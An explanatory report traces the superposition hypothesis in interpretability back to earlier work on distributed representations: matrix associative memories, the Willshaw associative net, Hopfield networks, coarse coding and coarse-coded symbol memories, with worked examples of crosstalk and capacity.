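# Origins of the superposition hypothesis in distributed representation research

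## What is the superposition hypothesis?

The superposition hypothesis is the claim that trained neural networks represent more features of their input than they have dimensions, by giving the features directions that are not at right angles to one another. According to the hypothesis, this is why many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. It belongs to interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Zoom In*, after finding that an image classifier spread its "car" feature over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) then reproduced the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to analyse mathematically. They did not present the idea as new, and said its close relatives included distributed representations, which neuroscientists and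 connectionists (researchers who model the mind with networks of simple units) had studied for decades.

The hypothesis matters to interpretability because a network with one feature per neuron would be comparatively easy to read. Bau (2024) explains in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that a researcher could list the features of such a network by listing its neurons. If features outnumber neurons, that method fails, and researchers must find the features some other way.

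### Units, features and directions

A neural network consists of connected units, also called neurons. Each unit outputs a number, its activation, which it computes from the activations it receives. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A weight can be negative, in which case the first unit inhibits the second, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The list of all the activations in a layer is the layer's activation vector. For a layer of two units, this vector is a point in a plane, and for a layer of 500 units, it is a point in a 500-dimensional space with one axis per unit.

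A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a wheel". A stricter definition is hard to give. Elhage and colleagues considered three and used the third, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

The hypothesis assumes that features correspond to directions. When a feature is present, the network adds that feature's direction vector, scaled by the feature's strength, to the layer's activations. If features 1 and 2 have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present at strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The network may need a complicated calculation to detect a wheel in an image, and only the last step, from the feature strengths to the activation vector, is a plain sum.

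Reading a feature back out takes a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For two vectors of length 1, the dot product depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A unit in the next layer computes a dot product when it multiplies each incoming activation by a weight and adds up the products. If its weights match the "wheel" direction, the total measures how strongly "wheel" is present. Many networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

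With several features of length-1 direction in play, the readout of feature 1 comes to

x₁ + x₂(W₁·W₂) + x₃(W₁·W₃) + …

The term x₁ is the true strength, and everything after it is interference, a false signal that the other active features add. If all the directions are orthogonal, every dot product in brackets is zero and the readout is exact. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, found a term of the same form in a model of memory and called it crosstalk.

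### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to represent a set of things is to give each one its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*. They defined a distributed representation as one in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps represent many things. One example is coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a broad range of values and the ranges overlap.

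Olah's *Distributed Representations* (2023) compares several codes for coloured shapes, an example taken from Thorpe (1989). Four shapes and four colours make sixteen possible objects. A local code needs sixteen units, one for "red circle", one for "red square" and so on. This is wasteful, but it lets the layer represent any set of objects at once, and a single later unit can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. Eight units are enough if four represent colours and four represent shapes. Four on-off units are also enough, because they have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, one for each object. With a code this compact, however, a later unit can no longer pick out most colours or shapes by a weighted sum.

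A code can be distributed without representing more features than it has dimensions. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent two unrelated features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, which makes them polysemantic, but the features do not interfere because their directions are orthogonal. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not enough to establish superposition. Superposition does imply polysemantic neurons because, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out, some neurons must respond to more than one feature if there are more features than neurons.

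### Three features in two dimensions

Now suppose that a layer of two units has to represent three features, A, B and C. Three orthogonal directions do not fit in a plane, but three directions at 120 degrees to one another do:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each has length 1, up to rounding, and each pair has a dot product of −0.5. The table gives the readouts when one, two or all three features are present at strength 1.

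| Features present | Activation vector | Readouts of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the output is exactly right. When A and B are both present, each halves the other's readout. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the layer is in the same state as if none were. Unequal strengths can erase a feature entirely, which the second row doesn't show. If A is present at strength 1 and B at 0.4, their readouts are 0.8 and −0.1. The ReLU sets B's readout to zero, so the output is the same as for A alone at strength 0.8.

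Whether overlap is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others and always at strength 1. A layer that avoided overlap could give A and B orthogonal directions and leave C out. If its readout of C is always 0, its squared error is 1 whenever C is present, which averages p. The layer with three overlapping directions has no error when a single feature is present. Its total squared error is 0.5 when two are present and 3 when all three are, so the average is 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

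At p = 0.5, the overlapping layer does slightly worse than the layer without overlap, with an average error of 0.56 against 0.5. The two have equal error at about p = 0.46. At p = 0.1, the overlapping layer does much better, with an error of 0.0165 against 0.1, and at p = 0.01 its error is more than sixty times smaller. The error from leaving a feature out is proportional to how often that feature occurs, whereas interference causes error only when at least two features occur together, which becomes rare much faster than the features themselves.

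This is why the hypothesis needs sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible features are active at any one time. Sparsity is plausible for many features, since most photographs, to use Bau's example, contain no dog's head. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks left out the less important features when the data were dense but represented them in overlapping directions when the data were sparse, in arrangements that included triangles.

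Few nearly orthogonal directions fit in a plane, but the number that fit in an n-dimensional space grows exponentially with n, even though only n directions can be mutually orthogonal. Features represented by nearly orthogonal directions interfere only slightly with each other.

Some of that interference will be positive, and a ReLU alone does not remove it. For example, if five feature directions are spaced evenly around a plane and one feature is active at strength 1, the readout for each of its two neighbours is 0.31. A network can remove this interference by adding a negative constant, called a bias, before the ReLU. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours' readouts to zero, but it also lowers the active feature's readout to 0.69. In a large space, the interference can be far smaller, and so can the bias that removes it, as long as few features are active and their small contributions do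 not add up.

Elhage and colleagues also drew support from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a smaller number of measurements. This is impossible in general, but often possible if most of the numbers are zero.

The geometry shows that a network could represent features in this way, but whether trained networks do so is an empirical question. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy models to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still makes the idea conditional on sparsity and a tolerance for some interference. It infers that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

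### Three uses of the word "superposition"

The word "superposition" is older than the hypothesis, and researchers have used it in three senses. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reports a broad definition from philosophy, by van Gelder (1991), in which two concepts are superposed if the same resources represent both. He meant this to cover both items stored as patterns over the same units and associations stored in the same set of weights. These two senses differ from each other and from the one that became current in 2020.

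Superposition of patterns means adding the activity patterns of several items together. If one item has the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) and another has (0, 1, 1, 0), their superposition is (1, 1, 2, 0). In *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, Anderson (1972) recalls an earlier model of his in which the entire memory was a sum of this kind.

Superposition in weights means storing multiple associations in the same connections. Kohonen's memory, for example, stores pairs of vectors, each consisting of a key and its datum. For each pair, it changes every connection by an amount proportional to the product of the two signals that meet there, and the changes for all the pairs add up. Presenting a key then retrieves its datum, with crosstalk from the other pairs if the keys are not orthogonal.

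The superposition hypothesis concerns superposition of features, which occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, regardless of how many are active at a given moment. When two orthogonal features are active together in a two-unit layer, their vectors add, which is a superposition of patterns but not of features. The triangle has superposition of features even when only A is active.

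Elhage and colleagues state the criterion using a matrix W whose columns are the feature directions. There is superposition if WᵀW, the table of all the dot products between those directions, has no inverse. For the triangle, this table has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. Every row adds up to zero, so strengths of (1, 1, 1) produce the same readouts as (0, 0, 0), and no inverse can recover the strengths from the readouts.

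From here on, this report uses the full names to distinguish the three senses. Overlap causes interference in all three, so their formulas often look alike. Similar formulas are therefore weak evidence that one line of work influenced another.

### Main works by date

- 1969: Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, argue that other devices can improve on the hologram as a model of associative memory.
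- 1972: Kohonen stores many associations in one matrix and defines a measure of the crosstalk between them.
- 1972: Anderson proposes a related memory for groups of neurons, in which the stored traces add together and interact.
- 1986: Hinton and colleagues set out the case for distributed over local representations.
- 1989: Thorpe describes a range of neural codes, from local to highly distributed.
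- 1991: Van Gelder argues that superposition is the defining mark of a distributed representation.
- 2013: Mikolov and colleagues find directions for properties such as gender in word vectors.
- 2020: Olah and colleagues give the name "superposition" to the spreading of a feature over neurons that mainly do something else.
- 2022: Elhage and colleagues demonstrate superposition of features in small trained networks and analyse when it occurs.

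## How did early networks store many memories in the same connections?

An associative memory stores pairs of items so that one item, the key, retrieves the other. Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, distinguished local stores, in which each location helps to store exactly one message, from distributed stores, in which a location may help to store several. Conventional computer memory is local, and Willshaw thought it coped poorly with damage and with slightly inaccurate keys. Brains seemed to cope better. The psychologist Karl Lashley had removed brain tissue from rats that had learned mazes, and found that the harm depended on how much he removed, not where.

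The hologram was a physical example of a distributed store. To make one, an experimenter splits a laser beam so that one part scatters off an object onto a photographic plate and the other goes straight to the plate, which records the interference pattern between them. Shining the direct beam alone through the developed plate recreates the light from the object. Every point on the plate has received light from every point on the object, so the image is visible through any part of the plate. One plate can also hold many pairs of light patterns, and either pattern in a pair retrieves the other. The physicist P. J. van Heerden drew the analogy with memory in 1963, and others proposed that the brain works like a hologram.

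In 1969, Willshaw and colleagues responded to the proposal that the brain stores memories like a hologram. They doubted that the brain could split its signals into frequencies as accurately as a hologram requires, and they considered the hologram's recall too noisy. For random patterns, the ratio of signal to noise is the size of the key divided by the combined size of all the stored patterns, so every new memory makes recall worse. They proposed instead a network that directly records which parts of two patterns occurred together. Van Heerden objected that their network could not recognise an image that had moved or changed size. They replied that neither his model nor theirs explained that ability.

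### Adding memories together in a matrix

The mathematics is simplest in the memory that Kohonen published in 1972. Kohonen cited both the 1969 network and a switching matrix by Karl Steinbuch, and presented his own model as a replacement for Steinbuch's. Its connections have graded strengths, whereas those of the 1969 network are either on or off. Call the first key a₁ and its datum b₁. The changes that store this pair form the outer product b₁a₁ᵀ, a matrix with one row per datum unit and one column per key unit. Each entry is the product of those two units' activations. To store a second pair, the network adds a second outer product to the same connections:

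W = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ

Recall multiplies this matrix by a key. If the keys have length 1, presenting a₁ gives

Wa₁ = b₁(a₁·a₁) + b₂(a₂·a₁) = b₁ + (a₁·a₂)b₂

The first term is the correct datum. The second is crosstalk, a copy of the wrong datum scaled by the similarity of the two keys.

For example, suppose each key has four active units at strength 0.5, which gives it length 1. Let the data be b₁ = (1, 0, 1) and b₂ = (0, 1, 1). The dot product of the two keys is 0 if they share no active units and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they share one.

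| Dot product of the keys | Recall from a₁ | Crosstalk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 0.25 | (1, 0.25, 1.25) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |

A threshold of 0.5 on each output would still recover (1, 0, 1) in the second case. The threshold fails when crosstalk accumulates. If three stored pairs each added 0.25 to the second output, that output would reach 0.75 and be counted as active.

Orthogonal keys remove the crosstalk, but a layer of n key units can have at most n of them. Sparse keys can be nearly orthogonal without that limit. If two random keys each have M of n units active, they share M²/n active units on average, and their average dot product is M/n after scaling to length 1. With 1,000 units, that is 0.5 for keys with 500 active units and 0.02 for keys with 20. Kohonen noted that patterns with many zeros are usually close enough to orthogonal.

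Sparse keys required more connections in his model, however, because he wanted the memory to work with only a random sample of its connections. He estimated that keeping the sampling error of a single stored pattern to 10 per cent would take more than 100 connections per datum unit for keys with no zeros, and more than 500 for keys with 80 per cent zeros. He also ran a simulation with 140 input units and 4,000 randomly placed connections, about a fifth of the number in a full matrix. He stored two patterns in it, with the second "superimposed" on the traces of the first. Keys that resembled a stored pattern retrieved that pattern, though some of its points were missing.

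Dense keys can also be nearly orthogonal if their entries have random signs, because the positive and negative products mostly cancel. Their dot product then has a typical size of 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 units. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) analysed models that rely on this property. These models use superposition of patterns, whereas Kohonen's memory uses superposition in weights, but the same kind of crosstalk limits both. Frady and colleagues calculated that such a network can hold about half a bit per neuron.

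### The capacity of a network of switches

The 1969 network, which its inventors called the associative net, is a grid of input lines running across and output lines running down, with a switch at each crossing. To store a pair of patterns, the network turns on every switch where an active input line crosses an active output line. A switch that is already on stays on. To recall the output pattern, the network sends pulses along the active lines of the input pattern, and the pulses pass through the switches that are on. An output line fires only if it receives a pulse from every active input line.

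Willshaw and his co-authors illustrated this with eight lines in each direction and four stored pairs:

| Input lines | Output lines |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 7 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 3, 4, 8 |

Together, the pairs turn on 32 of the 64 switches. Three of the four keys retrieve exactly the right pattern, but the key 1, 2, 3 retrieves 3, 4, 6, 7 instead of 4, 6, 7. Output line 3 fires because the third pair connected it to input line 2 and the fourth pair connected it to input lines 1 and 3, though neither pair alone would have caused the mistake.

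The capacity calculation assumes random, unrelated patterns, an accurate key and no damage. Suppose there are N input lines and N output lines, and every pattern has M active lines. After the network stores R pairs, the chance that a given switch is still off is about e^(−RM²/N²). Let p be the fraction of switches that are on. An output line outside the correct pattern fires only if all M switches connecting it to the active input lines are on, which has probability p^M. The expected number of false outputs is about Np^M. Keeping this to about one requires M = log N / log(1/p).

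Under that condition, the network stores the most information when half its switches are on. M is then log₂N, and a very large network stores about 0.69 bits per switch, out of a possible 1 bit. The network is therefore efficient only when patterns are very sparse. With a million lines in each direction, each pattern should have only about 20 active lines. The network can then hold about 1.7 billion pairs, but it stores 0.54 bits per switch rather than 0.69 because its size is finite.

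That is far more pairs than lines, but the comparison overstates the advantage of sparse codes because each pattern carries little information. Specifying which 20 of a million lines are active takes roughly 300 bits, compared with a million bits for a pattern in which each line is on or off at random.

This efficiency is surprising for a network that can turn switches on but never off. Willshaw and his co-authors explained that most switches are either still off or were turned on by only one stored pair. Input lines are shared much more, with each taking part in about 35,000 pairs at the capacity just given.

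Tolerating damage reduces capacity. The million-line network can still work accurately if a random half of the switches that should be on have failed, but each pattern then needs 84 active lines and capacity drops to about 39 million pairs. The same figures apply if the network is intact but half of each key is missing.

An overloaded network breaks down rapidly. To avoid this, Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins considered turning off a few switches at random each time the network learned a new pair. The fraction of an old pair's switches that are still on then falls exponentially toward the background level as the network learns more pairs, so the memory fades. Networks trained by gradual error correction lose old memories more abruptly. In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) attributed this abrupt loss to overlapping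 representations.

Several researchers arrived at similar designs. David Marr's 1969 theory of the cerebellum, which appeared slightly before the associative net, in effect treats the Purkinje cells as the output lines of such a network. In a 1970 review, the Edinburgh group noted that people in quite different fields had all come to store correlations and use thresholds to clean up the result.

### Hopfield's network and dense patterns

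In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described a network in which the same units hold both the key and the datum. His units took the values 0 and 1. In the version that later became standard, each unit is either +1 or −1, and the weight of the connection between two units is the product of their values in each pattern, summed over all stored patterns. Recall starts from an incomplete or corrupted pattern. Each unit repeatedly takes the sign of its weighted input until the network settles, ideally in the stored pattern.

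A calculation for the standard version, with random, unrelated patterns, shows how capacity grows with size. With N units and P stored patterns, the input to a unit, divided by N, is its correct value plus crosstalk from the other patterns. Each contributes a random amount of typical size 1/√N, and their sum is typically about √(P/N). A unit takes the wrong value when the crosstalk is larger than 1 in size and opposite in sign to the correct value.

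The error rate therefore depends on the ratio of patterns to units. At 15 patterns per 100 units, the typical crosstalk is 0.39, and about one unit in 200 is wrong after the first update. At 30 patterns per 100 units, about one unit in 30 is wrong. These errors feed into other units at the next update, so they can multiply. If a small proportion of wrong units is acceptable, the maximum number of patterns the network can store is a fixed fraction of the number of units. If every unit must be correct, that fraction shrinks slowly as the network grows.

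Doubling the size of a Hopfield network doubles the number of dense patterns it can hold. In an associative net, doubling both the input and output lines nearly quadruples the number of pattern pairs it can hold, if the patterns remain sparse enough.

### Van Gelder's definition

By the 1980s, researchers were using "distributed" for so many kinds of code that Feldman, in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986), thought the term was no longer useful. The philosopher Tim van Gelder tried to rescue it in his thesis and in his 1991 essay *What is the "D" in "PDP"?* (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, a name for connectionist modelling). The thesis, *Distributed Representation*, identifies the essence of distribution as semantic superposition, meaning "multiple contents represented over the same space". In such a scheme, a single point in the space of possible representations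 represents many contents at once.

Kohonen's matrix meets the criterion because, with dense keys and data, every stored pair contributes to every connection. A conventional computer memory also holds many items, but it does not qualify because it stores them in separate places. Van Gelder claimed that superposition excludes very many kinds of representation while including nearly all the standard examples of distribution, from the brain to optics. LibreTexts objects that superposition does not always separate connectionist representations from classical, symbolic ones, for instance when a concept is a collection of features.

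The associative net fits the criterion less clearly. Each of its input lines represents many patterns, but two particular pairs in the million-line network will almost never use the same switch. Whether the pairs are superposed depends on whether the "same space" means the whole grid or the switches that each pair turns on. The criterion also does not depend on the number of dimensions, so two orthogonal features spread over the same two neurons satisfy it, although they are not in feature superposition.

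### Feldman's case for compact codes

Feldman argued that between 3 and 100 units represent each concept. He rejected both a code with one neuron per concept and what he called holographic models, in which every unit helps to represent every concept. He considered most matrix memories holographic.

His main argument against using one neuron per concept was that the brain has too few neurons. Suppose the visual system distinguishes ten values for each of six properties, such as hue and orientation. That makes a million combinations, and representing each one separately at a million points in the visual field would take 10¹² neurons. He estimated that the brain has about 10¹¹. He worried less about individual neurons dying, because a few spare copies of each unit would solve that problem.

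His objection to the holographic models was that two concepts active at the same time would garble each other. His example was seeing one's grandmother at the White House. This problem comes from the superposition of active patterns, and it can arise even if the stored memories do not interfere with each other.

He also objected that the models needed too many connections. Linking a concept represented by N units to M other concepts takes N × M links, whereas a single intermediate unit reduces this to N + M. For a concept spread over 1,000 units and linked to 100 others, that is 1,100 links instead of 100,000. His third objection was that the patterns had no internal structure, so the models offered no way to answer a simple question such as what colour grandmother's hair is.

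Feldman then used Willshaw's mathematics to argue against the holographic view. It implies that a reliable memory of a million units should have about 20 active units per concept, which Feldman called "suspiciously close" to what a compact code would use. The figure supports his view that each concept uses few units, but the code is still not local, because each of those units takes part in a great many memories.

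He accepted that highly distributed models had been useful for studying learning and generalisation. But he thought much of this work described how whole networks behave and did not establish how the brain represents a concept.

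## How can a few broadly tuned units represent many things?

If a group of units represents each concept, a designer still has to decide how many concepts each unit should help represent. Geoffrey Hinton addressed this question in a 1984 technical report, which became the basis of his 1986 chapter with McClelland and Rumelhart in *Parallel Distributed Processing*. To their own surprise, they argued in the chapter that a network should use coarse coding, with each unit tuned to a wide range of features, to represent a feature accurately with few units.

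A unit's receptive field is the range of inputs that activate it. Overlapping receptive fields were familiar from biology, but according to *Value Cell Encoding Strategies* (1985), a University of Rochester technical report, researchers had only recently begun to analyse how useful they might be elsewhere.

### Accuracy grows with the size of the receptive field

Suppose a layer of on-off units has to represent the position of a dot on a square sheet. One group could represent the dot's horizontal position and another its vertical position. This is accurate for a single dot, but with two dots the layer does not record which horizontal position goes with which vertical one.

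A local code avoids that problem by dividing the sheet into small squares and giving each square a unit. But n units provide only √n squares along each side of the sheet, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many units. In a space of k dimensions, accuracy grows as the kth root of n, so a million units can distinguish only ten positions along each axis of a six-dimensional space.

In a coarse code, each unit has a circular receptive field of radius r. The centres are scattered at random over the sheet, and the fields overlap. Hinton and colleagues measured accuracy by moving the dot along a straight line and counting the different sets of active units it produces. The set changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a field, so the number of distinguishable positions is about twice the number of fields on the line.

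The line passes through every field whose centre is within a distance r of it. On a flat sheet, those centres lie in a strip of width 2r. In three dimensions they lie in a cylinder with a cross-section of πr². In k dimensions, the cross-section grows as r to the power k − 1. The number of centres in this region is also proportional to n, so the accuracy a follows the rule

a ∝ n r^(k−1)

For k = 1, the exponent is zero, so the radius has no effect and broad tuning gives no advantage. Each receptive field is an interval on a line, which has two ends regardless of its length.

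For k = 2, doubling the radius doubles the accuracy. The table is for a 100 by 100 sheet with 1,000 units, ignoring edge effects. The last column gives the average information each unit carries when one dot is present, which would be 1 bit if the unit were active half the time.

| Code | Positions distinguished along a line of length 100 | Active units per dot | Bits per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 32 | 1 | 0.01 |
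| Coarse, radius 5 | 200 | 8 | 0.07 |
| Coarse, radius 10 | 400 | 31 | 0.20 |

A single active unit narrows down the dot's position less when its field is large, but the combination of active units narrows it down more, because the edges of larger fields cut the sheet into more pieces. The gain is much greater in higher dimensions. An edge segment in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, including its position and orientation, and doubling the radius of the fields makes its code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate.

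Hinton and colleagues suggested that this might explain why some units in the visual cortex have large receptive fields. The fields might serve to locate a feature precisely, although other researchers often saw them as a step towards recognising the feature wherever it appeared.

The rule assumes that a unit switches on and off exactly at the edge of its field. It also leaves out cases where the dot enters and leaves a field without crossing another edge in between, which returns the layer to an earlier code. Such cases are rare if many fields cover each point.

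### Why the fields cannot be too large

The drawback of large fields is that the layer cannot reliably distinguish items that are close together and present at the same time. Suppose two dots are 8 apart on the sheet with fields of radius 10. A third dot halfway between them would activate about 31 units on its own, but the first two dots have already activated nearly all of those. On average, the third dot adds only a third of a unit to the active set. About seven times in ten, it adds none, and the layer is in the same state as if the third dot were absent.

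If each unit counts the dots in its field, the code can handle a few neighbouring dots but not many. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues recommended making the fields about as wide as the distance between dots that are present together. Coarse coding therefore needs sparse features. If half the units in a local code would already be active, broader tuning can only make the code worse.

What later units must do with the code also limits how coarse it can be. Nearby dots activate nearly the same units, so they have nearly the same effect on the next layer. This works when the right response to one position is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours, but a task that requires opposite responses to adjacent positions needs narrower fields. Coarseness tends to increase when one coarse-coded layer acts on another, and Hinton and colleagues thought units within each layer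 would probably have to inhibit one another to counteract this.

### Units that stand for sets of words

The principle also applies to items that do not lie on a continuous scale, such as words. Each unit responds to a set of items, and the overlap between the active units' sets identifies the item.

The sets of items that units respond to have to suit the task. Hinton and colleagues considered three-letter strings made of *w* or *l*, then *i* or *e*, then *g* or *r*. Only *wig* and *leg* are words. Six units, one for each letter, give every string a different pattern, but no weighted sum of their activations can separate the words from the other strings. Together, *wig* and *leg* contain the same letters as *weg* and *lig*, so if both words pass a threshold, at least one of those non-words must pass it too. Units for the pairs *wi* and *le*, together with the unit for *g*, solve the problem.

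They then considered a task that seems to favour local codes: linking a word's spelling to its meaning. Words with similar spellings usually have unrelated meanings, but similar patterns of activity tend to have similar effects. A layer with one unit per word could link each spelling to its meaning without confusion. They asked whether shared units could do the same.

Their network has three layers. The first represents the letters of a word and their positions. The last represents elements of meaning, called sememes, such as "animal". The middle layer consists of word-set units, each of which responds to every word that passes a simple spelling test. One might respond to all four-letter words beginning with HE, and another to all words with at least two Ts. A set such as "all words meaning *nice*" is not allowed, because the unit could not recognise its members from their letters.

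Each active word-set unit sends input to every sememe that belongs to any word in its set. A sememe becomes active only if it receives input from all the active word-set units. For example, suppose *cat* activates one unit for words beginning with CA and another for words ending with AT. The first also sends input to the sememes of *cab*, and the second to those of *hat*. The sememes of *cat* receive input from both.

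All the correct sememes become active, but others may join them by chance. Suppose a given sememe occurs in a fraction p of all words, each set contains w words, and each word activates u word-set units. If the sememe is not part of the current word's meaning, it can receive input from a unit only through one of the other w − 1 words in that unit's set. The probability that none of them has the sememe is (1 − p)^(w−1). A false positive requires every one of the u units to provide input, which has probability

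f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

For example, let p = 0.01, w = 40 and u = 10. The probability that none of the other 39 words has the sememe is 0.99³⁹, or about 0.68. Each unit therefore provides false input with probability 0.32, and all ten do so with probability 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

In this example each word uses ten units and each unit is shared by 40 words, so 4,000 words need only 1,000 word-set units. But the error rate f applies to each sememe separately, so with 1,000 sememes about one word in 80 will activate a false one. Increasing w to 80 halves the number of units to 500 but raises f to 0.0024, so each word activates more than two false sememes on average, along with about ten correct ones.

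The method works only if meanings are sparse, with each sememe occurring in few words. If each sememe occurred in a tenth of all words instead of a hundredth, the false-positive rate in the original example would be 0.85, too high for the method to be useful.

The false-positive formula has the same form as the one for the associative net, which also requires input from every active line. The connection is documented, since Hinton and colleagues cited Willshaw's 1981 analysis of networks of this type, along with unpublished work by V. Dobson and David Zipser.

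Word-set units respond by design to words with unrelated meanings. A unit for words ending with AT responds to *cat*, *hat* and *mat*, so it is polysemantic with respect to meaning. A coarse-coded position unit is not polysemantic, because all the positions it responds to are neighbours. If each word counts as a feature, a layer that represents 4,000 words with 1,000 units also has more feature directions than dimensions. But the researchers constructed this code, so its efficiency does not show that a network would learn one like it.

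### Generalisation and resistance to damage

Hinton and colleagues thought that the overlap between patterns had benefits beyond saving units, including automatic generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by strengthening the connections from ten active units, and six of those units are also active for gorillas. The pattern for gorillas then produces six tenths of the effect without any training. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it weakens the connections from the units that all apes share, and the liking for onions becomes specific to chimpanzees.

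When the items are unrelated, the same transfer is unhelpful, and Hinton and colleagues noted that people then call it interference. Orthogonal patterns would prevent both interference and generalisation.

Distributed patterns also make it easier to add a concept. A local code needs a spare unit with suitable connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, the chance that even one unit is connected to all six units in a particular set is one in a million. In a distributed code, small changes to many existing connections can create a new pattern.

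To study the effects of damage, Hinton and colleagues trained a small version of the word network. It had 30 letter units, 20 word-set units and 30 sememe units, and the sememe units were also connected to one another. The network learned 20 words with randomly chosen meanings and then produced the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. Because it had as many word-set units as words, the experiment did not test whether sharing units among words reduces the number needed.

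Removing one word-set unit slightly raised the error rate for several words instead of erasing one of them. In 10,000 tests with a missing unit, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which produced the exact meaning of another word. The connections between sememes pulled an uncertain meaning towards a familiar one. Hinton and colleagues compared this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which people with brain damage may read PEACH aloud as "apricot".

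Hinton and colleagues also added noise to all the connections of the word-set units, which reduced accuracy from 99.3 per cent to 64.3 per cent. (The starting figure was lower than 99.9 because the network had to respond faster in this test.) When retrained, the network improved much faster than it had from the same level of accuracy the first time. It even improved on words left out of the retraining. All the words used the same weights, so correcting the weights for some words removed noise that had affected the rest. The researchers thought this spontaneous recovery distinguished distributed representations, because a network with a separate unit for each word would not show it.

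### How many symbols can a coarse-coded memory hold?

The word-set layer represents one word at a time. Several models of the 1980s instead used overlapping codes to hold many items at once, and their designers found workable settings by trial and error. In *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988) worked out how many items such a memory could hold.

Their memory consists of N on-off units. Each symbol's pattern is an arbitrary subset of these units. To store a symbol, the memory turns on every unit in the symbol's pattern without changing any weights. A symbol counts as present if all its units are on. This is a superposition of patterns, except that a unit that is already on stays on instead of adding up its inputs.

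The danger is a ghost, a symbol that appears to be present although nobody stored it. Suppose three symbols have the patterns {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3}. Storing the first two turns on all four units, so the third appears as well. In general, inspecting the units cannot distinguish a ghost from a stored symbol. Rosenfeld and Touretzky defined a memory's capacity, k, as the number of symbols it can hold before the risk of any ghost exceeds a chosen limit. (This k has nothing to do with the number of dimensions in the scaling rule.)

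The calculation is simplest if each unit belongs to each symbol's pattern with the same probability s. After the memory has stored k symbols, a given unit is still off with probability (1 − s)^k. An unstored symbol avoids becoming a ghost if at least one unit in its pattern is off. The probability that a given unit is in its pattern and off is s(1 − s)^k, so the symbol becomes a ghost with probability

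[1 − s(1 − s)^k]^N

If s is too large, the stored patterns fill the memory quickly, and if it is too small, other symbols have so few units that the stored patterns easily cover them all. The best value is s = 1/(k + 1). For large k, the memory can then represent about P·e^(0.368N/k) symbols, where P is the acceptable risk that any ghost appears.

Under this formula, the number of units needed depends much more on how many symbols are held at once than on the size of the vocabulary. Holding 50 symbols at once from a vocabulary of 15,625, with a 1 per cent risk of a ghost, takes about 1,940 units. Doubling the vocabulary adds only 94 units, whereas doubling the number of symbols held at once doubles the total.

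Rosenfeld and Touretzky compared four ways of assigning patterns:

| Scheme | How it assigns units | Number of symbols | Risk of a ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded overlap | Limits how many units any two patterns share | Less than e^(0.367N/k) | 0 |
| Random patterns of fixed size | Draws the same number of units for every symbol | About 0.0086·e^(0.468N/k) | 1% |
| Random receptors | Includes each unit with probability s | About 0.01·e^(0.368N/k) | 1% |
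| Separate slots | Divides the units into k groups, each holding one symbol in binary code | e^(0.347N/k) | 0 |

Limiting how many units any two patterns share guarantees that there are no ghosts, which are patterns that appear to be stored but aren't. If every pattern has 11 units and no two share more than two, five stored patterns can cover at most ten units of any other, so no unstored pattern is fully active. Such patterns are hard to find, though. A computer search took several minutes for a memory of 200 units that could hold five symbols, and the time grew exponentially as the permitted overlap increased.

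Because the slots in the slot scheme share no units, comparing it with the overlapping schemes shows how much of the efficiency comes from overlap. With 400 units and ten symbols held at once, the slot scheme can represent about 1.05 million different symbols, compared with about 1.2 million for random patterns of fixed size. The large vocabulary therefore comes from using combinations of units, which doesn't require the stored items to overlap. The advantage of the overlapping schemes is that each symbol always has the same pattern, so a later unit can detect it with one fixed set of connections. In the slot scheme, a symbol has a different pattern in each slot, so detecting it means checking every slot.

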